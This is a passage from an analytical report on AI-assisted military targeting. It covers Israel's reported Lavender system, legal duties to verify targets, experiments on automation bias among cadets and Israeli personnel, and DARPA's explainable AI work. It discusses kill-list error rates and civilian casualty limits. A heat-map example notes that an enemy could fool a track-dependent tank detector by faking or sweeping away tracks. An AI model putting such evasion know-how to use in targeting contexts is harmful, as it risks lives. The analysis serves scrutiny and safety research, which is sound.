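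The sources' dates are hard to reconcile too. The approval to adopt Lavender's lists without further checks reportedly came about two weeks into the war. Another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. A third source said everyone Lavender marked went into the tracking software a few weeks later, when ground troops had entered Gaza. Nobody has published a count of the strikes that began with a Lavender score.

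The military denies the central claims. Its spokesperson told the magazine that no such kill list existed, and that the tools only assist officers, because an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the sources' accounts, reported that the military called Lavender a database in its first response. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) later published a longer reply to claims that the systems select targets autonomously. According to Wolf, Israel's position is that staff verify these targets just as they would without AI.

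Both sides could be partly right. A rule may require an independent examination while the people who carry it out spend 20 seconds on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, relays the allegation that cells of staff used the tools to generate targets at unprecedented rates, a pace that would strain any review procedure. The military's records could settle much of this, since they might show the time spent on each name and how many names the analysts rejected. If about one name in ten was wrong and the analysts were good at finding errors, they should have rejected close to one in ten.

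Until someone releases those records, much depends on how credible the anonymous officers are. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender investigation, told GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* that some of his sources are whistleblowers who want Israelis to know what is happening, while others talk openly because they think everything the military does in the war is justified. The second group has less reason to exaggerate how permissive the rules were. B. said he trusted the statistical method more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Such views make it less likely that the accounts are pure invention, but the same journalists chose and questioned all the sources.

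The officers' testimony only partly fits the view of many commentators that the 20-second check was a case of automation bias. B. said that staff checked carefully at first and stopped when they found that Lavender was usually right, which is how trust based on performance develops. But by the magazine's account, the military then made it a rule to accept Lavender's output and asked officers to treat it much like an order. Another source said that the military handled mistakes "statistically". An officer who doubts a name but approves it because the procedure requires nothing more is relying on the machine without necessarily trusting it.

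Later reporting also places more emphasis on commanders' choices. Sir David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, the cause was bad human rules, not malfunctioning machines. He also warned against jumping to conclusions, since Israel had given no outsider independent access. An interviewee in the NZ Herald said the military seemed to have raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, and argued that this, together with the systems' speed and questionable accuracy, led to more deaths. The military replied that an officer must approve every recommendation and that the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians.

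The limits on civilian deaths support Omand's view. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior member, where the military had previously allowed none. B. said the figure fell to five after a week and later rose again. A classifier does not set such limits, so even a perfectly accurate Lavender would have left them unchanged. But Omand's distinction is too sharp for the wrongly listed names, because the software made those errors and a human rule let them through.

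### The duty to verify a target

The main legal rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. Israel has not joined the protocol, but Wolf thinks the rule is probably also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

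"Feasible" usually means practicable, given both humanitarian and military considerations. This makes the rule more flexible than the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, which a state must obey whatever the military disadvantage. Under Article 57 a commander may weigh the lives a further check would save against the time and staff it would take and the targets that would be missed. Wolf gives the example of a measure that halves a system's errors. It is worth much more when 20% of the names are wrong than when 1% are, so it may be obligatory only in the first case.

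He argues that the duty applies at every stage, starting well before a reviewer sees a name. It covers choosing the method and features, measuring the error rate, setting the threshold and, finally, locating the person. A careful decision about who is a lawful target achieves little if the bomb hits the wrong house. Errors at different stages also accumulate. If 90 per cent of the names on a list were right, and the tracking software placed the right person at home 90 per cent of the time, only about 81 strikes in 100 would reach a member of the group.

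Amnesty International found a possible location error in an Israeli strike that killed 40 people in Gaza's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood on 10 October 2023. A Hamas member who lived on an upper floor of the targeted building was out at the time. It is not known whether either AI system had any part in choosing that building.

There is an argument that a score nobody can explain can still help to meet this duty, because the law requires verification but does not require a commander to know how each piece of evidence came about. Armies act on tips from informants whose reasoning is just as hidden and whose error rate nobody has measured. A tested score at least lets a commander compare methods. Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should list more civilians by mistake than people do, and if it lists fewer, refusing to use it could lead to more civilian deaths.

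However, the duty concerns the particular person someone is about to attack, and an error rate only describes the list as a whole. An officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong still doesn't know which names are wrong. The officer can ask an informant how he knows something and whether he might be mistaken, but can't question a bare score in this way. The measured rate also stops being valid when the threshold drops or half the population moves.

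Much of the disagreement is about what further checks were feasible. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that in war there is no time to investigate every target, and that a junior militant does not justify an analyst's hours. At an hour per name, 37,000 names would have taken 100 analysts 37 days of ten hours each. That is a heavy burden, but the military's target division alone had hundreds of staff. An hour might have been enough to check who was now carrying a phone, though not for the full investigation that Israel used to carry out on senior commanders.

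The targets' low rank also weakens the source's argument. Another officer said the military would not use expensive bombs on such unimportant men. If they matter that little, the military loses little by waiting until someone has checked their names. Delay would matter more if the target were a rocket crew about to fire.

On this reasoning, an unexplained score can be a good reason to open a file on someone, and it can count as evidence alongside sources that use different data. It is poor support for a strike when a quick, feasible check might show that the person is a civilian. A record of whose phone the data came from and when someone last confirmed that would help more with the check than an explanation of the model.

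### Lawful strikes on a larger scale

The law could also fail to limit destruction even if reviewers caught every error. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, presents an argument he developed with Yuval Shany, a fellow Israeli law scholar. The law of war permits armies to attack enemy forces but does not require them to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find enough targets. If people can find 100 lawful targets in a year and software can find 50 in a day, a shortage of targets no longer limits attacks.

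The rule of proportionality does little to limit the total number of civilian deaths, because commanders apply it to one attack at a time. It forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with its military advantage. Suppose a lawyer approves 100 strikes, each expected to kill two civilians. If software finds 1,000 targets of the same kind, the lawyer can approve them all by the same reasoning, and the expected number of civilian deaths rises from 200 to 2,000.

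Israeli officials have described a similar jump in capacity. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military's AI-based target division produced 100 new targets a day once it was running in the 2021 war, whereas staff had at times produced 50 a year. Figures that +972 Magazine compiled from several sources show how many targets Israel struck.

| War in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
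|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Intelligence sources said that when the Israeli air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day in 2014 and 2021, it ran out of targets of military value within a few weeks. In 2023 it struck more than twice as many a day for five weeks, as Shereshevsky and Shany would predict. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

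However, the table also supports the main objection, that a force determined to strike widely may do so with or without such software. Israel already had its AI-based target division in 2021, yet it struck fewer targets a day than in 2012. The larger change in 2023 was in policy. According to +972 Magazine, the military first decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, regardless of rank, and then turned to automation because staff could not investigate tens of thousands of people by hand.

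Some of the bombing needed little help from software. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the military calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. A former intelligence official said that Hamas was present in every building in Gaza, so anyone who wanted to make a high-rise a target could find a way. Without the Gospel, Israel might have bombed more such buildings and fewer homes of junior militants, and killed at least as many people.

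Shereshevsky accepts that this is an open question and that his argument is theoretical, unlike his experimental work on whether people defer to machine advice. Both explanations can be true, since a policy of killing every member has much less effect if nobody can find the members. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare wars with similar aims but different software, which they cannot do with Gaza alone.

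He and Shany suggest stricter rules for strikes that such systems help plan. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian deaths exceeded a fixed number, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. States would have to agree on what counts as high value, and a defender that knew the number could protect its fighters by surrounding them with more civilians.

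## Experiments on following machine advice about targets

Outsiders cannot count how many of Lavender's errors the reviewers in Gaza caught. In an experiment, researchers decide which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people follow it. Several teams have run such experiments using military tasks, and three of those teams tested soldiers or cadets. They generally found less deference to machines than critics of military AI expect, though no participant was choosing a real target.

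### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Suppose an analyst decides whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, then hears the software's answer and may change her own. The advice can make her answer better or worse only when it differs from her first judgment. Appropriate reliance therefore has two measures: how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right resist wrong advice. Rarely switching suggests algorithm aversion, and rarely resisting suggests automation bias.

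Either score means little without the other. An analyst who never changes her mind accepts 0 per cent of the correct advice and resists 100 per cent of the wrong advice. One who always follows the advice scores 100 and 0, and one who switches at random 30 per cent of the time scores 30 and 70. Each pair adds up to 100, because a person who switches with probability *s*, whatever the advice, corrects a share *s* of her errors and keeps 1 − *s* of her right answers. Only a sum above 100 shows that she can tell good advice from bad. For example, if she accepts correct advice in 30 cases out of 40 and resists wrong advice in 54 out of 60, she scores 75 and 90, for a sum of 165.

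When the software's advice matches a participant's first answer, nobody can tell from her final answer whether she relied on the advice. A fair test therefore has to record what participants thought before they saw the advice.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used features such as the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. The last five rounds were harder.

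In most test rounds, participants then read a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. The text described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The researchers randomly made each recommendation right or wrong, so about half were right regardless of how the text described the adviser.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They switched more often when the adviser was supposedly well tested. They followed the human more than the AI when both were supposedly well tested, but followed the AI more when both were still in testing. People who had got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score.

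The best-known result is the curve in the title. The researchers combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index of "AI background". They expected people with no background to distrust AI, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to fall in between. This pattern is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their grasp of a subject. In their model, the chance of switching after AI advice starts at 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaks at 25 per cent and falls to 16 per cent for those with the most.

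The curve counts every switch after AI advice, including those in which the AI rightly corrected someone. It therefore shows how reliance varies with background, and automation bias is only part of that. The drop at the end is also less secure than the rise. In the published model, the logarithm of the odds of switching varies with the index *x* as

1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

which peaks at *x* ≈ 0.42 and gives the 16 per cent only at *x* = 1. The highest score anyone in the sample achieved was 0.86, where the formula gives about 19 per cent. About three-quarters of the participants scored below 0.31, so for most of them the fitted curve only rises. A few highly informed people account for the rest of it, and just 25 participants answered both of the quiz questions about AI correctly.

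Another result is closer to the two measures. It concerns people who had done badly in practice, and counts only their switches from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. About half of these switches were improvements among participants with the least AI background, rising to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Knowing more about AI may therefore help people choose when to defer to the machine, even if it hardly changes how often they do. But the calculation leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, so it yields neither measure.

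Few of the participants could do the task well. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, where guessing would give 2.5. People who can barely tell one aircraft from another have little basis for judging the advice they get, so a trained analyst might behave quite differently.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets training to be US Army officers at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only for AI advice and only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

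| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, while the two groups' aversion rates were almost the same. The simple percentages, 3.9 for the cadets and 9.0 for the civilians, are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. The model uses only the trials with wrong advice, so its estimated chances of following that advice are about twice as high. As the AI was wrong about half the time, the cadets faced about 258 wrong recommendations and followed 20, or 7.8 per cent. The civilians followed 143 of about 796, or 18 per cent. The model then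 adjusts slightly for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

The aversion figures need more caution because they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. According to the paper, the analysis covers trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets did five rounds each and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which makes about 519 trials with advice, almost exactly the number in the table. The AI should have contradicted the cadet in only half of those, since there were two possible answers and the advice was right at random. If the table does include trials in which they agreed, a cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms.

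That would explain an otherwise very strange result. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, so 229 cases of aversion would mean that they refused correct advice about nine times out of ten. More probably, in most of those cases the cadet's first answer was already right. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the test, about 200 of their 258 first answers were right, and they switched in about 29 of the other 58. If the time limit reduced their accuracy to 65 per cent, they switched in about 29 out of 90.

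By this rough estimate, the cadets accepted between a third and a half of the correct advice when they had been wrong, and resisted about nine-tenths of the wrong advice when they had been right. The two percentages add up to between 120 and 140, so the cadets could to some extent tell good advice from bad. The same calculation with the civilians' practice accuracy of 52 per cent gives a sum below 100, which is no better than switching at random.

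People can show little automation bias and still agree with many of a machine's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, some cadets had already made the same error on their own, and the advice left it in place. If they are added to the 20 who switched, cadets would have agreed with between 30 and 43 per cent of the AI's wrong identifications. Greater resistance to the AI's advice would not have caught most of these errors, because the cadets needed to be better at recognising aircraft.

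Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better calibrated, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI but were more cautious about it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the reverse was true of the civilians. In the model, though, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, so the curve from the first study does not explain the gap. Other differences between the groups might explain it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries. The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited, who received a tiny amount of course credit.

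The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The paper treats the cadets' response as a sign of justified confidence. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but the adviser described that way was wrong just as often, and cadets received no feedback in the test rounds that could have revealed this. A supplier's exaggerated accuracy figure might influence a staff officer in the same way.

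### When keeping one's answer makes sense

Someone who rejects correct advice may distrust machines, or may simply be confident in their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate the two. Whether a person ought to switch depends on how accurate they are compared with their adviser. Suppose a cadet is right with probability *a*, the adviser with probability *r*, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they disagree, the chance that the cadet is right is:

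*a*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r*]

When a cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time disagrees with an adviser that is right 70 per cent of the time, she has a 59 per cent chance of being right, so she should keep her answer. If the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, her chance drops to 27 per cent and she should switch. With two possible answers, the rule is to follow whichever is more accurate, the cadet or the adviser. A good cadet who reads that an algorithm is "still undergoing testing" has no particular reason to think it is more accurate than she is, so she may keep her answer without being averse to algorithms.

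Almost any adviser more accurate than chance is worth following for a civilian who is right 52 per cent of the time. Some of the civilians' extra switching was probably a reasonable response to their own low accuracy, but it led them into error because the advice was no more accurate than chance.

A commander looking at a map symbol often has no initial judgment of his own to compare with the software's label. He can still ask for another sensor or hold fire, but if he has to decide on the label alone, he will rely on the software, much as the civilians should have relied on any reasonably good adviser. Showing him the image might reduce that reliance more than warning him about automation bias would.

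### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied decisions closer to actual targeting than the aircraft task, which was simple and had a right answer. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and tested how it affected decisions to strike. Some of the intelligence came from AI and some from human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

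Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers, especially when they expected a lot of harm to civilians. The team found no evidence of automation bias, even though the participants came from the military that critics accuse of approving Lavender's names in seconds. Earlier work on drones also suggests that risk affects trust. According to Brookings' *Trust but Verify*, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found in 2017 that American troops trusted aircraft with pilots more than drones when ground forces were under fire, though drone operators disputed the findings.

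However, a preference for human intelligence is not necessarily a mistake. An officer who would bomb a house on a colleague's recommendation but hesitates to do so on a computer's may be undervaluing the computer or overvaluing the colleague. The researchers would need to know which recommendations were right to tell the difference. The comparison is still evidence against the theory that officers defer to a machine because they think it more objective than a person.

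The effect of added information is harder to interpret. According to the abstract, explainable features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information "eliminated the gap" between the groups. Neither account includes the size of the original gap or of the change, so the practical effect is unclear. If approvals of AI-based strikes rose from 58 to 60 per cent, few commanders would notice, but a rise from 40 to 60 would add 20 strikes for every 100 proposals.

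It also matters which strikes the added information led people to approve. Suppose 100 proposals include 80 sound and 20 mistaken ones, and officers at first approve half of each. If more information raises approval of the sound proposals to 70 per cent and lowers approval of the mistaken ones to 20 per cent, total approvals rise from 50 to 60 and mistaken strikes fall from ten to four. If it raises approval of both kinds to 60 per cent, the total is also 60, but mistaken strikes rise to 12. Either result is consistent with a closed gap in approval between human and AI intelligence.

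Shereshevsky himself calls it a single study with clear limitations. He says researchers should now study when people rely more on AI and when they rely less, instead of assuming that they always defer to it.

### Direct sight and stated trust

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* describes a set of experiments in which AI advice had no detectable effect. The researchers think participants were confident enough in what they perceived directly to decide without it. They warn against assuming that the same would happen on a real battlefield.

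The result suggests that automation bias has limits, since people who can see the scene for themselves may give the machine little weight. The result probably applies better to a soldier watching a street than to a headquarters that knows the street only through sensors. The finding of "no detectable difference" also depends on the number of participants. An experiment with 50 people in each group, half of whom would choose correctly without help, has a good chance of detecting a change of 28 percentage points but would often miss a change of 10 points. With 1,000 people in each group, it could detect a change of about 6 points.

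Paul Lushenko ran a survey experiment to study what makes American officers willing to work with AI. According to Brookings, their willingness depended on a "tightly calibrated" mix of technical, operational and oversight considerations. They cared about what the system could do, what the mission was and who supervised it. This is good news for commanders who worry that troops will either embrace or refuse AI wholesale.

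But Lushenko's survey measured trust rather than reliance, and the same officers might behave differently with a live system. Earlier work by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that cadets were similarly cautious. They trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use. The cadets in the aircraft experiment behaved broadly in line with that attitude, but nobody has yet shown the same for officers at work.

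### From a short survey to a targeting cell

The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, whereas a targeting cell may work for months, and its staff learn from the system's record. Participants in the aircraft experiments could not learn this way, because they saw at most ten recommendations, half of them wrong, and did not find out which. People come to trust real systems that are repeatedly right, as Patriot was before it misclassified friendly aircraft. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiments therefore leave out consistent accuracy, one of the best-documented causes of the error they were designed to measure.

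The order of events differs too. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to answer before they saw any advice, and the screen then reminded them of their answer. Reviewers using Maven or Lavender see the software's proposal first. Someone who has already decided that an aircraft is friendly has a judgment to defend, while someone who starts from a red box labelled "tank" may look mainly for signs of a tank. Answering first probably made the participants look more independent than reviewers who see the machine's answer first. A practical safeguard would be to let analysts judge a sample of images before the software reveals its label. This would take time, but it would make the analysts an independent second sensor, as in the earlier launcher example.

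The aircraft task involved neither fatigue nor quotas. RUSI attributes the reported checks of under a minute in Gaza to a likely mixture of automation bias, analyst fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. A survey participant can reject a recommendation without consequence, but a reviewer with a quota who rejects a name has to find another and perhaps explain the delay to a superior. Even someone with no bias towards machines would reject fewer names under those conditions.

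The studies contain a little evidence about the effect of pressure. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, a modest increase, though the pressure was also modest. High stakes seem to have the opposite effect, since the Israeli participants became more reluctant to rely on AI when more civilians were at risk. A targeting cell in a major war faces both high stakes and constant time pressure, and none of these experiments shows which effect would be stronger. The balance could also change during a war if staff become used to decisions that alarmed them in the first week.

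Low stakes could distort the results in either direction. Participants who don't care about the outcome may click through without reading the advice and keep their first answers, which would look like aversion. Others may treat the survey as a test of character. Israeli personnel answering questions about AI and civilian deaths, after two years of public argument about Lavender, might well have been more careful than they would be at work. Anonymity reduces this problem but does not remove it.

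Officers may also be under orders to accept a system's output, as some reportedly were with Lavender. Kahn and colleagues note that when standard procedures require more trust than the system's accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior leaders, not with the operator's psychology. They propose studying this in laboratory experiments with teams. Such experiments could also test how much a commander relies on an analyst who has already accepted the machine's advice, which none of the individual tasks did.

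The aircraft experiments also measured only one form of automation bias, which is following wrong advice. They did not test whether people miss a target when the software fails to alert them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is a large one for an army that uses detectors to search video.

Despite these limits, the experiments are good evidence against the claim that people naturally defer to machines in all circumstances, since West Point cadets and Israeli personnel both declined to do so. They are also more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting rates. If officers consistently become more cautious when civilians are at risk, that tendency may well hold in combat. The cadets' figure of 8.3 per cent almost certainly would not apply to a tired reviewer checking his three-hundredth name, and there is no sound way to adjust a figure from a 12-minute survey to fit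 those conditions.

An army could measure how often reviewers accept mistaken recommendations by planting known errors in an exercise. Suppose the system is usually right and one recommendation in 50 is a planted error. To estimate that rate to within about ten percentage points, the army would need roughly 100 planted errors, and therefore 5,000 recommendations. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 42 hours, or a little over four hours for each of ten analysts. Running the exercise over several long shifts, with and without a quota, would show whether the analysts catch fewer errors as they tire and as their trust in the system grows. The army would also have to track how often they reject correct recommendations, because analysts who know about the planted errors can catch them all by rejecting everything.

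## DARPA's explainable AI programme and later work

In the Israeli experiment, explainable features made military personnel less averse to AI-based recommendations, but this does not show that they made better decisions. DARPA had taken up the wider problem in 2017 with a four-year explainable AI programme, which paid researchers to build software that could explain its outputs and to test whether the explanations helped people use the software well. Other institutions have since asked for explainable military AI, but their demands differ.

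### What the demands require

In 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, listed in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The one closest to explainability, "traceable", requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documents. An army could meet this standard without explaining any single output, so the principle does more to address opaque data and secrecy than opaque models. It also doesn't specify how much understanding is appropriate for a commander.

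Wood lists the International Committee of the Red Cross among the bodies that consider explainability important. In 2021 the committee recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The wording refers to a weapon's effects, such as what it will hit and when, so a weapon with an uninterpretable neural network might be allowed if its users could reliably foresee what would trigger an attack. The proposed ban would not cover Maven or Lavender, and neither would the treaty definition under discussion at the United Nations.

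Kwik and Van Engers (2021) accept in *Algorithmic fog of war* that the law of war does not regulate opaque AI directly. They conclude, however, that using a fully opaque weapon could still violate it, because nobody could adequately foresee or explain what the weapon does. They recognise that armies want such models because simple rules work only for simple tasks, and a crowded, changing battlefield favours models that learn. They urge states to build in some interpretability during development. Their analysis mainly concerns robots and leaves out software that only supports tactical decisions.

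American policy has since put more weight on speed. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the renamed Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". One of its projects, on deterrence, is supposed to produce "interpretable results", but the strategy sets no general requirement for explainability. It orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it but does not name the 2020 principles. It also calls for the forces to receive the latest models within 30 days of public release. Engineers would have to check again that an explanation method works each time a model is replaced.

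### What DARPA tested

According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme aimed to make models more explainable while keeping their accuracy, and to enable users to understand, appropriately trust and manage them. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, define an explainable system as one that can give its reasons, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. A user who knew a system's strengths and weaknesses and how it would behave could judge fairly well how much to trust it, even without knowing its reasons.

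DARPA chose two problem areas. In data analytics, software flags items in large collections of images, video and text, and an analyst decides which to report and which to pursue. Many flagged items are false alarms. In autonomy, an operator sends a self-directed vehicle on simulated missions, reviews afterwards why it behaved as it did, and decides which tasks to give it next. An analyst may have hundreds of alerts waiting, and so has less time to study each explanation than an operator reviewing a finished mission.

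Eleven teams developed explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams modified neural networks to learn features people could name. Others built models with a readable structure, or fitted surrogate models of the kind Marijan describes. The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation, which tested an explainable system with all, some or none of its explanations, and compared the results with those of an ordinary system that could not produce explanations.

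The explainable system had to be compared with the ordinary one because making a model explainable can change its accuracy. Suppose users get 70 per cent of cases right with the ordinary system, 65 per cent with the explainable one when its explanations are off, and 72 per cent when they are on. The explanations add seven points, but an army that switched from the ordinary system to the explainable one would gain only two.

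About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, some 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Turek, the programme's second manager, presented the main findings in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and they were more useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make people perform worse.

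*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a successful test of explanations in the video game StarCraft II. Participants first did a task alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper and explanations of its behaviour. CAMEL, the software that wrote the explanations, identifies causes by adding or removing a concept that a person would recognise and recording how the AI's behaviour changes. Participants understood the helper better and performed better after the explanations, and the team found no significant improvement without them. But the researchers had designed the task so that the helper had clear strengths and weaknesses, and players had a strong incentive to learn them, two conditions that may be absent in a headquarters.

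In 2021 the programme's managers and its evaluator concluded that no universal method of explanation existed, because developers, operators and commanders need different explanations. They had hoped for a computational model of how explanation works, but the psychology team produced only a descriptive one. They had also dropped a plan to test every team on common problems, so the results cannot be used to rank the methods. They found some evidence against the assumption that explainability reduces accuracy. One technique, which checked whether a network's evidence for a label resembled the evidence it had used in training, raised accuracy on a set of aircraft pictures from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent.

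Unusually, DARPA insisted on testing explanations with people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) analysed 97 papers that had done so, but still judged such evaluations sparse. A later study reported by MIT Lincoln Laboratory similarly found that researchers often do not test explainable AI on the people who are supposed to understand it.

### A heat map of a tank

Heat maps are among the most common ways to explain the output of image software. Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published one widely used method, Grad-CAM, in 2017. It marks the parts of a picture that raised a network's score for a chosen class, such as "tank".

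Suppose developers trained a tank detector on winter pictures in which most tanks had left tracks in the snow. The network might have learned to respond to the tracks. To find out, an engineer runs a picture through it and looks at the last of the layers that still keep track of position. This layer produces a stack of coarse grids, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. The engineer then calculates how much the tank score *y* would change if the values in grid *k* rose slightly, and averages the result over the grid's *Z* cells. That average is the grid's weight:

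*α*ₖ = (1 ÷ *Z*) × Σᵢⱼ ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value of grid *k* in row *i* and column *j*. A grid has a large positive weight if more of its pattern would make "tank" more likely, and a negative one if it would make it less likely. The heat in each cell is the weighted sum of all the grids, with negative totals set to zero:

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ × *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

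Finally, the software enlarges the result to the size of the picture and overlays it in colour. The invented example below has four cells and three patterns.

| Part of the picture | Hull pattern (weight 0.1) | Track pattern (weight 0.5) | Tree pattern (weight −0.2) | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left: the tank | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Upper right: trees | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Lower left: faint tracks | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
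| Lower right: deep tracks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |

The deep tracks glow almost seven times as brightly as the tank. To test whether the detector depends on the tracks, the engineer can edit them out of the picture and run the detector again. If the score collapses, the detector depends on them, and the developers can add pictures of tanks on bare ground to the training data. Until they do, a commander should expect the detector to miss tanks after the thaw. An enemy who learned of the flaw could sweep away real tracks or make false ones with a tractor.

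In practice the patterns are not labelled "hull" or "track". The heat map shows only where the evidence was, so the engineer has to guess whether the network responded to the shape of the tracks, their darkness or the broken surface of the snow. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives the example of a husky picture whose heat map for the correct label looks much the same as the one for the wrong label "transverse flute".

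The map is also coarse. In one common network, each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide, so a distant tank of 40 pixels by 20 would fill about three cells, too few to show whether the network had used the hull or the tracks beside it. A bright patch on the hull would not rule out a decoy either. If the detector draws no box around a vehicle, an analyst has no reason to ask for a heat map.

These limits fit Wood's view that explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters. An engineer with hundreds of maps can notice that they repeatedly highlight the tracks, but an officer with one map sees only a coloured patch near something already labelled a tank, which may simply make the label more convincing.

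### Examples, counterfactuals and uncertainty

Software can also explain a label by showing the training pictures that most influenced it or most resemble the new picture. If the five nearest pictures all show tracks in snow, even someone who knows nothing about neural networks may spot the problem. Turek describes a system from Rutgers University that chose examples to teach radiologists why an algorithm had diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting the condition itself. This helps calibrate trust, because someone who can predict the algorithm's answer can learn where it goes wrong, but predicting a detector's output doesn't establish whether a tank is there.

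A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the output, such as "without the tracks, the label would be lorry". This suits commanders, who often want to know what would change the assessment. With images, though, the smallest change that alters the label may be scattered pixel changes too faint to see. The explanation is useful only if the software is limited to changes that could happen in the world.

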